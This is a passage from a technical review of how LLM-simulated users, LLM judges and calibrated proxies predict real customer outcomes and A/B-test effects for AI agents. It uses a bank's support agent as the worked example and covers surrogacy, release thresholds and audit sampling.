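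The User-Sim Index summarises how closely a simulator resembles people, on a scale from 0 to 100. It averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: style, how the user gives information, how the user handles uncertainty and questions, and reactions when something goes wrong. For each habit within these four, with rate M in the simulator and H in people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score is 100 minus the difficulty gap, and the sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match those of people.

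One group of participants had a total score of 92.7 against the others, while the highest-scoring simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had 76.0. But the total score is a poor guide to success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, yet its difficulty gap was 8.1 points, the same as the gap between groups of people, compared with 11.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The simulators overrated the agent most on how human it seemed. GPT-5.1 overrated this by 55% of the scale and overall performance by 18%, but its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's.

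The rule that checks the database was barely related to people's verdicts. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the rule marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rule is too narrow. Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar mismatch but attributed it to the ratings. Their three raters read 150 transcripts, and 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory had failed the task, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample.

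Both explanations can be right, because a customer can't see that the agent refunded the wrong item, and a database check doesn't measure how exhausting the agent was to deal with. The bank therefore has two real measurements, and a simulator that predicts one may not predict the other.

### Where the two studies agree and clash

Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite and that agents succeeded more often with most or all of the simulators than with people. The studies differ on how badly GPT-4o simulates a customer. Its difficulty gap was 15.1 points with Seshadri and colleagues' American participants but 9.6 in the larger study, only slightly more than the 8.1-point gap between groups of people.

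Differences between the participants explain part of this. About half of Seshadri and colleagues' American participants spoke African American Vernacular English, while only 12% of the people in the larger study were Black. Counting only speakers of Standard American English brings the gap to 11.7 and removes more than half of the difference between the studies.

The tasks probably explain some of the rest. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by averaging over all their simulators, so chance variation in five runs could not distort it. They also had GPT-5 check whether participants had played their part properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. This screening may have removed some of the customer mistakes that caused most of the failures in the other study, making people look more like simulators.

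The two studies also tested different agents, and nobody has tested GPT-5.2 with the first study's participants or GPT-4o with the second's. The data therefore can't show how much of the remaining difference comes from the agent.

### Whether the ranking of agents survives

Neither study can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with real people. The simulator's error could easily differ between agents. For example, if one agent is better at following policy and another is better at noticing customers' mistakes, simulation could rank the wrong one first, because noticing mistakes matters more with real customers than with simulated ones.

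Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They took 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games, and had six simulators play those users with nine agents. A language model labelled each user's reactions, and an agent's score rose when users accepted its work and fell when they corrected or rejected it. The researchers then compared the agents' ranking from the simulated sessions with one from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, scored the same way.

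The best simulator at ranking the nine agents, from *SimulatorArena*, ordered 30 of the 36 pairs correctly (Kendall's τ = 0.67). A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 ordered 26 correctly, although it resembled real users more closely both on average and in individual sessions. One language model labelled both the real and the simulated reactions, so its biases may have inflated the agreement between the rankings.

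One case shows how a simulated user can miss a difference between agents. A user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the image files, while the other supplied only text prompts for an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also created ten kinds of faulty simulated user, including some that favoured one agent, approved broken work or pursued a different goal. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of them. Three other evaluation methods detected five or six each, but all missed favouritism, the fault most likely to distort a ranking. The team's own method detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults.

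A bank might instead check whether different simulators rank agents the same way. Bodhwani and colleagues replaced their simulated customer with a model from another company, and the rank correlation between the LLM judge and the task check across 25 agents hardly changed (0.93 instead of 0.94). They also gave the simulated customers six personalities. The average success rate of 12 versions of an agent fell from 47% to 27%, but their order stayed similar (rank correlation 0.83). Several of those versions were deliberately crippled and therefore easy to rank. Both tests used only simulated conversations, so they can't reveal an error that all the simulators share.

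### A discrepancy that depends on the task and the user

In the notation of the Kennedy–O'Hagan model, these results mean that the discrepancy depends on the user group g as well as on the agent and task x:

f_R(x, g) = ρ f_L(x) + δ(x, g).

A correction to the average score depends on the mix of users in the paired data. Suppose the bank's simulated customers don't distinguish between groups A and B. The bank tests two versions of its agent where 90% of customers belong to group A and 10% to group B, then expands to a country where the shares are 30% and 70%.

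| Success rate | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | 60% | 58% |
| Real customers, group A | 60% | 57% |
| Real customers, group B | 48% | 54% |
| Real customers at home (90% A, 10% B) | 58.8% | 56.7% |
| Real customers abroad (30% A, 70% B) | 51.6% | 54.9% |

At home, the simulator's scores are 1.2 points too high for version 1 and 1.3 points too high for version 2, so a constant correction seems to work almost perfectly across versions. Abroad, the corrected scores are still 58.8% for version 1 and 56.7% for version 2, so the bank chooses version 1. Its real success rate there is 7.2 points lower than predicted, and version 2 would have scored 3.3 points higher than version 1.

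If w is the share of customers in group A, the average discrepancy is w δ_A + (1 − w) δ_B. For version 1, with ρ equal to 1, δ_A is 0 and δ_B is −12 points, so the average moves from −1.2 at home to −8.4 abroad. A change in the mix of tasks can also shift the average. If the bank answers its easiest questions on a help page, the agent is left with harder ones, and the old correction is no longer accurate.

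The bank can estimate the discrepancy separately for each group and reweight if its trial includes enough customers from both. With 500 home customers, only 50 would come from group B, and the estimate for version 1 abroad would have a standard error of 5.0 points. With 250 from each group, the standard error would be 2.4 points. Even then, the bank has to assume that group B customers abroad behave like those at home.

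Describing the group in the prompt is cheaper but unreliable. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a name and city from the participant's country, the difficulty gap shrank by 7.9 points for India but grew by 8.6 for Kenya. Telling the customer to be less polite reduced the gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Zhou and colleagues prompted for more human behaviour in general, such as revealing information gradually and showing frustration. On 50 tasks, the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, partly because the simulated customers now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people.

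### Training simulators on real conversations

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, learned the corrections from data instead. A language model compared what real users had written with what four simulators would have written at the same point, and turned the differences into instructions. Their system, CUE, learns to generate such instructions for new imaginary users and adds them to the prompt of any model, along with examples of real messages. They compared it with people's success rate of 61% on customer-service tasks from a successor to τ-bench, using 483 human conversations with GPT-5.2. The simulated rates were wrong by the following number of points:

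| Model playing the customer | Ordinary prompt | RealUserSim (profiles from real chats) | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |

CUE almost halved the error with one model, made little difference with another and increased it with the third. Without retraining, it also did better than RealUserSim on a writing task. Using GPT-5.4 Mini, documents written with simulated users differed in quality from those written with the matching people by 2.2 points on a ten-point scale with CUE and 5.8 with RealUserSim. Documents from two people doing the same task differed by about 0.9 to 1.5 points. The writing comparison didn't include an ordinary prompt, so it doesn't show that CUE was better than no repair. Kantharuban and Mueller also didn't test whether CUE ranks agents correctly.

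Another approach is to train the simulator on real users' messages. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of a small assistant against different simulators and asking 283 people to compare the assistants. People preferred the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real chats won 58.1% of the time.

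The gain held on 1,024 separate tasks taken from real conversations and graded by language models. The better assistant beat the untrained one 68.4% of the time. The graders also gave the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator a 55.4% win rate, an improvement that people had not noticed. The advantage of training on real chats was largest for open-ended work such as creative writing and was not statistically significant for maths or coding.

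This kind of repair may not work for customer service. Suh and colleagues followed the method of an earlier simulator, UserLM, which had also learned from chats with AI assistants. On the customer-service tasks in Kantharuban and Mueller's comparison, UserLM's success rate was off by 39 points, a larger error than any of the ordinary prompts produced.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Prompted models cover the task well but sound artificial, while most trained simulators sound more natural but cover the task less well. Real conversations still outscore the best simulator by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on coverage. Training may be more useful for predicting reactions. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), ratings from simulators trained on real logs correlated more strongly with people's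 ratings than ratings from prompted models did. A bank with its own chat logs could train a simulator on some of them, but it would need separate conversations to check the simulator.

### Simulated tools

τ-bench simulates the customer but runs its tools as real code, so the same call on the same database always has the same result. Some tests also have a language model make up the tools' responses. Yao and colleagues cite ToolEmu, which does this to look for dangerous mistakes by agents. The method avoids building or risking a real system, but it adds another discrepancy. A made-up response might show a lost card as active after the agent has blocked it, or accept an account number that the real system would reject. The second error would make careless agents look better than they are.

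Small error rates add up over a conversation. The agent took about eight actions in each of Seshadri and colleagues' simulated conversations. If a simulated tool gave the right response 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, only 85% of conversations would be free of tool errors.

Paired data are much easier to collect for tools than for customers. The bank can send thousands of recorded tool calls to both the simulated tool and the real software running on a copy of its database, and count how often the responses differ. It should also run some full conversations with each and compare the final databases, because one wrong response can change every call that follows.

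## Randomised experiments: does a change in the proxy predict a change in the real outcome?

The bank already has an agent in service, so many of its decisions are about changes to it, such as a new prompt or a different underlying model. Before releasing a change, the bank wants to know its treatment effect on customers. Write d_L for the change in the proxy's score and d_R for the change in the real outcome. In the Kennedy–O'Hagan model,

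d_R = ρ d_L + [ δ(new version) − δ(old version) ].

Any discrepancy that the two versions share cancels out of the estimated effect, but one that differs between them distorts the estimate. The proxy that agrees better with people can be worse at predicting the effect of a change, as with the two simulators that predicted reactions to the chatbot's old and new descriptions.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found the same problem in social science experiments, including one on communicating scientific consensus in 27 countries. Several language models matched people's responses about equally well, with average errors of 24.3 to 26.1 percentage points, but some estimated treatment effects much less accurately than others. The estimates of treatment effects got worse when prompts were chosen by how well they reproduced the answers of untreated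 people, which are often the only data a team has before an experiment.

### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced this problem with surrogate outcomes, which they measure because the outcome they care about takes too long to observe. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared some of these drugs with a placebo. Two of them, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died taking them than taking the placebo.

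Schultzberg (2026) concludes in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a biomarker can correlate with survival across patients without predicting how a treatment affects survival. The drugs changed the heartbeat and also affected survival in some other way. The bank's more confidently worded version is a milder case, because only the judge's score rose.

### Surrogacy and comparability

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by Joel Persson, Mårten Schultzberg and Sebastian Ankargren of Spotify, adapts the medical theory to language models. Suppose the bank runs an A/B test entirely on simulated customers and wants to know the effect on real ones. The bank could analyse the simulated outcomes in the usual way if they had the same distribution as real outcomes, but the researchers consider this unrealistic and look for weaker conditions.

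Let W be 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one, and let X be what the bank knows about a customer beforehand, such as age. The first condition is surrogacy:

E[ f_R given X, f_L and W ] = E[ f_R given X and f_L ].

E stands for the average. Among customers with the same characteristics and the same proxy output, the average real outcome does not depend on the version. The proxy therefore has to capture everything about the change that matters to customers.

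The analyst then uses past experiments with people to learn the calibration function

c(X, f_L) = E[ f_R given X and f_L ].

The other condition, comparability, is that this function stays the same in the new experiment. The past data must also include the combinations of X and f_L that occur in the new one. If both conditions hold,

real effect = average of c(X, f_L) with the new version − average of c(X, f_L) with the old version,

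where both averages are over simulated customers. To see why, take the customers who get the new version. Their average real outcome is the average of E[ f_R given X, f_L and W = 1 ]. Surrogacy lets the analyst drop W, and comparability allows the use of a function learned from earlier experiments. The same holds for the old version, and random assignment ensures that the two groups of customers are alike. The proxy doesn't have to get the level or scale right, because the calibration function corrects both.

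Surrogacy is harder to satisfy than it looks. The bank's LLM judge, which passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures, violates it even when those rates are the same for both versions. With the old version, which resolves 60% of problems, 82% of the transcripts that the judge passes are real successes, as are 18% of those it fails. The new version resolves 65%, so the judge passes 69% of its transcripts instead of 66%. Applying the old percentages to the new transcripts gives

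0.69 × 0.818 + 0.31 × 0.176 = 0.619,

a gain of 1.9 points instead of 5. The mistake is to assume that a pass means the same thing for both versions. A better agent has more successes among its passes, and also among its fails.

### A test on headlines

Persson and colleagues tried their method on A/B tests run by the website Upworthy. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded how many clicked. The researchers took the two most widely shown headlines from each test and kept the 417 tests in which exactly one of the two was a question, so the treatment was phrasing a headline as a question.

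GPT-4o mini predicted the click rate of each headline, and the researchers averaged ten answers per headline to reduce noise. They then learned three calibration functions from these predictions, the length of the headline, the week of the test and the number of headlines in it. One was a straight-line regression, and the other two, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, combine many small decision trees and can learn curved relationships. The calibration drew on all 3,603 usable tests, but the correction for each test was learned only from the other tests.

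| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect | Distance from the human effect (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.116 | 100% | – |
| Language model, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

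The raw predictions had the right sign but understated the harm of questions by more than half. Linear calibration helped a little. According to the paper, the flexible methods "close the gap", meaning that sampling error could explain the remaining difference, but their best estimate was still about a third too small. For the random forest, the 95% interval for the remaining gap is from slightly below zero to more than 80% of the human effect, so the data are also consistent with a calibration that recovers very little of that effect.

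### Checking the calibration on past experiments

The researchers also propose a test that can expose a bad calibration. If surrogacy holds and the calibration function is right, then for each version

average of [ f_R − c(X, f_L) ] = 0

in experiments that the analyst did not use to learn the function. An average clearly different from zero means that something is wrong.

They learned the calibration from the earliest 80% of the question tests and checked it on the latest 20%. Linear calibration failed because its predicted click rates were 0.20 percentage points (3.8 standard errors) too low on average. The random forest and the boosted trees were off by 1.6 and 1.4 standard errors, and both passed.

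This check pooled headlines with and without questions, so it tested the overall level of the click rate, not the difference between the two kinds. The calibration that failed the check also missed the effect on these headlines, but a calibration that is 0.1 points too low for both kinds can fail and still give the right effect. A calibration can also pass and give the wrong effect if it is 0.1 points too high for headlines with questions and 0.1 points too low for the others, because these errors can cancel when pooled.

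Passing is also weak evidence that the proxy will work for a new kind of change. In a simulation, the researchers learned a calibration function from two past treatments and applied it to a third. The proxy didn't register part of the third treatment's effect. The estimate was 0.12 too high for the past comparison, where the true effect was 0.30, and 0.14 too low for the new one, where the true effect was 0.72.

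An analyst can calculate a worst-case error from how much the old and new data overlap, but it may be too large to be useful. The distributions of X and f_L in the early and late headline tests overlapped by only about 18%. This gives a worst-case error of 3.3, although a click rate can't change by more than 1. The actual error was thousands of times smaller, partly because click rates had shifted by about the same amount for both kinds of headline.

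Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the research, calls the headlines a near-ideal case because the treatments are short texts of one kind, the outcome is a click, and language models were trained on a lot of text about what makes headlines engaging. Changes to a layout, an algorithm or a price are harder cases for the proxy. A bank that adds a button for freezing a card has no past experiments with such a button, so it can't learn whether the proxy captures what customers will do with the button.

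Training the model on the company's own data may help, depending on the kind of data. A model trained on chat logs learns how customers usually behave, but not how they respond to changes. Persson and colleagues expect surrogacy to be more plausible if the training data come from past experiments and record which version each customer saw, provided the new change resembles the old ones.

For anything else, the bank needs a pilot with real customers. The researchers choose its size by minimising

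(pilot customers × cost per customer) + (all customers × loss per customer × probability of a wrong decision).

A larger pilot is worthwhile when a mistake would be expensive or when the change is unlike those in the calibration data. The bank can combine the pilot's result with the calibrated prediction, as in prediction-powered inference.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when such combinations make a randomised experiment more precise, and how to divide a budget between people and predictions. People remain in the experiment, so the language model's errors don't bias the result. As with human labels, the saving is modest unless the predictions correlate strongly with the real outcomes.

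Long-term outcomes require an additional assumption. If the bank cares whether customers stay for five years, the language model has to predict satisfaction after a conversation, and satisfaction has to predict staying. Suppose the effects of changes on the proxy have a correlation of 0.8 with their effects on satisfaction, which have a correlation of 0.8 with their effects on staying. If the errors at the two steps are unrelated, the effects on the proxy and on staying have a correlation of only 0.64.

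### Surrogacy across many changes

Schultzberg's own paper addresses a question closer to the bank's routine. A team makes hundreds of changes a year and wants to know which it can release on the proxy's evidence alone. To do this, the team needs a large d_L to go with a positive d_R across changes of the same kind. He calls this trial-level surrogacy, a term from medicine, where each clinical trial contributes one pair of effects. Here each pair comes from one change the team both scored offline and tested on customers.

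Schultzberg proves that neither this property nor surrogacy within an experiment implies the other. Suppose every change makes the agent's replies one or two points more thorough, and within each experiment thoroughness is the only thing that affects customers. Surrogacy then holds in every experiment. But suppose customers like thoroughness in half of the experiments and dislike it in the other half, so that d_R is +1 or −1 whatever the size of d_L. The bank then can't use the gain in thoroughness to predict whether a new change will help.

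The bank's judge shows the opposite case. It violated surrogacy within an experiment, where calibrating individual transcripts turned a 5-point gain into 1.9 points. But as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, d_R is exactly 1.67 × d_L for every change to the system, so the change in its score correctly predicts the real change. The bank needed only the averages for each version and didn't have to match transcripts to customers.

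To learn the relationship, the team needs a record of past changes, and both columns of that record are noisy. Schultzberg's running example is a support agent, for which the real outcome is that the agent resolves the problem without a hand-off or another contact within seven days. The record holds 200 changes with these properties:

| | Standard deviation of true effects (points) | Standard error of each measured effect (points) | Reliability |
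|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80 |
| Resolution rate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.50 |

The true effects have a squared correlation R² of 0.60. The measured effects show only

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.24,

and a team that saw this figure might abandon a useful judge. The correction is to subtract the known noise from each variance. The measured variances are 5 and 0.18, and the true ones are 4 and 0.09. The covariance, 0.465, needs no correction if the two sets of errors are unrelated. So R² is 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.50 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low on average. The corrected one was 0.03 too high, although any single estimate was typically off by 0.17.

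The correction fails if the errors are correlated, as they may be when the judge scores the same conversations that the A/B test measures. An unusually easy batch of customers raises both the judge's score and the measured outcome. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the corrected R² averaged 0.98 instead of 0.60.

It can also fail if the record contains only changes that passed an earlier check. Schultzberg cites Nubank's customer-support agent as a production example of comparing judge scores with business outcomes. Such records are still rare. In Nubank's case, poorly graded versions never reached customers. With the low scores removed, the remaining scores vary less. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the remaining variance is barely larger than the noise, so subtracting the noise leaves a denominator close to zero, and an R² of 0.60 appears as 1. A team can correct for this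 if it knows the rule used to screen the changes.

### Release, test or drop

With the corrected figures, the bank can calculate how likely a change is to do harm. Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a joint normal distribution. In his example, the average change raises the judge's score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05 points. For a new change with a measured gain of x points in the judge's score, the real effect has

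mean = 0.05 + (0.465 / 5) × (x − 0.5)

standard deviation = √(0.09 − 0.465² / 5) = 0.216 points.

The 5 in both lines is the variance of the measured score, including noise, because the bank sees only the measured gain. If x is 2 points, the predicted real gain is 0.19 points, and the probability that the real gain is zero or negative is 19%.

Suppose the bank accepts a 10% risk. It releases a change without a trial when the mean is at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which happens when x is at least 2.94 points. It drops a change when the probability of a real benefit is at most 10%, which happens when x is −3.02 or lower. Everything in between goes to an A/B test. The thresholds depend strongly on how well the proxy predicts real effects:

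| True R² between effects | Release without a trial above | Released | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 points | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even a judge with an R² of 0.9, far better than a team is likely to have, would replace fewer than half of the trials. A noisier score also raises the threshold, from 2.94 to 5.18 when the R² is 0.6 and the standard error of the judge's score doubles from 1 to 2 points.

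A change that scores exactly at the threshold has a 10% risk of failing to help. Most released changes score higher, so only about 5% of them would fail to help. However, if a team keeps revising a change until its score just clears the threshold, the change doesn't have this lower average risk. Repeated revision also favours versions whose scores are too high by chance.

The bank has to estimate all these figures from its own record, which adds risk. Schultzberg's simulated teams had a 5% limit on harmful releases and stayed well below it on average. But 20% of the teams with 100 past changes exceeded the limit, compared with 6% of those with 400, and in the worst case 17% of releases brought no benefit.

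The past changes must also be of the same kind as the new one. Suppose a bank pools small prompt edits, which barely affect the score or customer outcomes, with switches to much better models, which improve both. The score and outcomes will be strongly correlated in the pooled data even if they are uncorrelated within each group. Schultzberg constructs a case in which R² is zero within each group and 0.81 in the pooled data. A bank that relied on the pooled figure would use the score to decide which prompt edits to release, even though the score doesn't predict whether a prompt edit helps.

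### A judge whose errors differ between versions

Repeated scoring can't correct for a judge that makes different mistakes on the old and new versions. In Schultzberg's example, the old version succeeds on 63% of tasks and the new one on 65%, a real gain of 2.0 points. The judge passes 90% of the old version's successes and 5% of its failures. If it passed the new version's successes and failures at the same rates, its score would rise by (0.90 − 0.05) × 2.0 = 1.7 points, which is smaller than the real gain but has the right sign.

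Now suppose the new version writes in a different style, and the judge passes only 87% of its successes:

old version: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 0.5855

new version: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.5830

The real gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. A real loss can also appear as a gain if the new version runs on the same language model as the judge, because language models tend to give higher scores to their own writing.

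If the bank knew only that each error rate differed by at most three points between versions, a measured loss of 0.25 points would be consistent with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2. To narrow this range, people have to grade transcripts from both versions. Estimating a three-point difference in the judge's pass rate on successful transcripts, with a standard error of one point, takes about 2,000 successes per version. To find that many, people would have to grade more than 3,000 transcripts from each version. Those human grades alone would estimate the real gain with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the judge would add little to the decision it was supposed to make cheaper.

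### Two analyses of the same headlines

Schultzberg also applied his rule to the Upworthy archive. He kept 183 headline changes, each from a separate test, and grouped them by the first text feature that had changed. GPT-4o mini rated each headline from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get, without withholding the point to attract clicks. The real outcome was the click rate.

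Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. At a 10% risk, the threshold for choosing a headline without a trial was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change went to an A/B test. The estimates for separate groups of changes reached 0.15 at most, but each group had only 9 to 27 changes, too few to tell whether there was a relationship.

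This result differs from the earlier one, in which flexible calibration recovered the effect of questions to within sampling error, perhaps partly because the language model had a different task. Persson and colleagues asked it to predict clicks, while Schultzberg asked it to rate informativeness. An uninformative headline can still attract clicks by withholding the point, so there was little reason to expect the ratings to predict clicks. Schultzberg chose this mismatch to show that a precise score can be useless for a decision.

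The two analyses also answer different questions. Persson and colleagues estimated one average effect over 417 tests, while Schultzberg asked whether the proxy could tell good changes from bad ones. Suppose question headlines change the click rate by −0.3, −0.1, 0 and +0.04 percentage points in four tests, an average of −0.09. A model that predicts −0.09 every time gets the average right but doesn't help in choosing among the four. The result from Persson and colleagues would support a general policy of avoiding questions, but an editor choosing between two particular headlines needs evidence that the proxy can tell which is better, and Schultzberg didn't find it.

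### Predicting survey experiments

The largest collections of paired effects come from social science. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans. They prompted GPT-4 to answer in the role of many imaginary participants in each condition, and used the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

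*Nature* later published a revised version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which covers 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and prominent open-weight models also did well. But the predicted effects were systematically too large. In a commentary on the study, Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, says they were around twice the real size. He also notes that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican participants, and that averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone.

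In the Kennedy–O'Hagan model, predictions twice as large as the real effects correspond to a ρ of about 0.5, which a team could estimate and use to correct the predictions. A study planned from the raw predictions would be too small. Suppose a researcher expects an effect of 4 points and recruits enough people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the real effect is 2 points, the chance is only 29%, and the researcher will probably conclude that the treatment doesn't work.

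The high correlation may also overstate how well the model ranks similar treatments. It is calculated across very different experiments, so some of it may arise because the model can predict which topics and questions produce large effects, as with the pooled prompt edits and model switches. The published study also examined 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, usually on the same outcome. Correlations were lower across their 606 effects, though still comparable with those of pooled expert forecasts. A bank comparing several prompts for one agent has a task more like a megastudy.

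Other studies report similar results. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, close to the 0.87 for 119 experts, while GPT-3.5's correlated at 0.07. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) studied experiments on behaviour in everyday settings rather than surveys. Its method predicted the outcomes of 276 such experiments with 78% accuracy, but was less accurate on complex social issues.

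*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 154 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is the effect of one change on an outcome. In an interaction, that effect depends on something else, as when a new wording helps older customers but not younger ones. Only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect, and most of its effects were larger than any value in the original study's interval. When the original study found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced one 71.6% of the time.

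That last figure matters most to a product team, because many changes to a working product do almost nothing, and a simulator that finds an effect in most of them would give the team many false leads. Newer models predict survey answers much better than GPT-4, but the results on statistical realism are a reason not to assume that they also predict effects better.

### Failures that a working rule hides

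Suppose the bank's record is good enough for it to start releasing changes without an A/B test when they raise the judge's score by at least 2.94 points. From then on, the bank tests only changes that move the score by between −3.02 and +2.94 points. It no longer learns what happens to customers when the score rises a lot, even though it now relies on the score to release those changes. It also never finds out whether a change it dropped because the score fell would have helped.

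The relationship can weaken in ordinary work, as engineers learn what the judge scores highly and make changes that raise its score without helping customers. Schultzberg simulated a break in this relationship. In each period, a team considered 150 changes and released about 19 of them without a trial. After the break, once the gain in the true score passed 2 points, larger gains came with smaller real gains and eventually with harm. The share of releases that failed to help rose to 31%, or about six per period, which was three times the accepted risk.

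The remaining A/B tests gave almost no sign of this. A monitor that compared their results with the predictions raised an alarm after the break in only 1.7% of the simulations, which is less often than it had raised false alarms before the break (4.7%). Schultzberg proves that no analysis of the A/B tests alone can determine the rate of harm above the threshold, because any such rate is compatible with the same results below it.

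The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the would-be releases anyway. If a team audited only the releases it had doubts about, the results would be unrepresentative. In the running example, released changes should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. A single audit is too noisy to check this, since its result typically differs from the prediction by 0.37 points even when the model is right. With 25 audits, the average error has a standard error of 0.07 points, so it would be easy to detect if releases had stopped helping customers.

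When the simulated team audited 40% of its releases, it detected the break in 96% of the simulations, typically within three or four periods. It then returned to testing everything, and the number of bad releases after the break fell from 59 to 23. A team that released more changes per period could audit a smaller share and still detect a break as quickly. The audited changes can go live with the others while a small share of customers stays on the old version for comparison, so an audit uses some traffic but doesn't delay the release.
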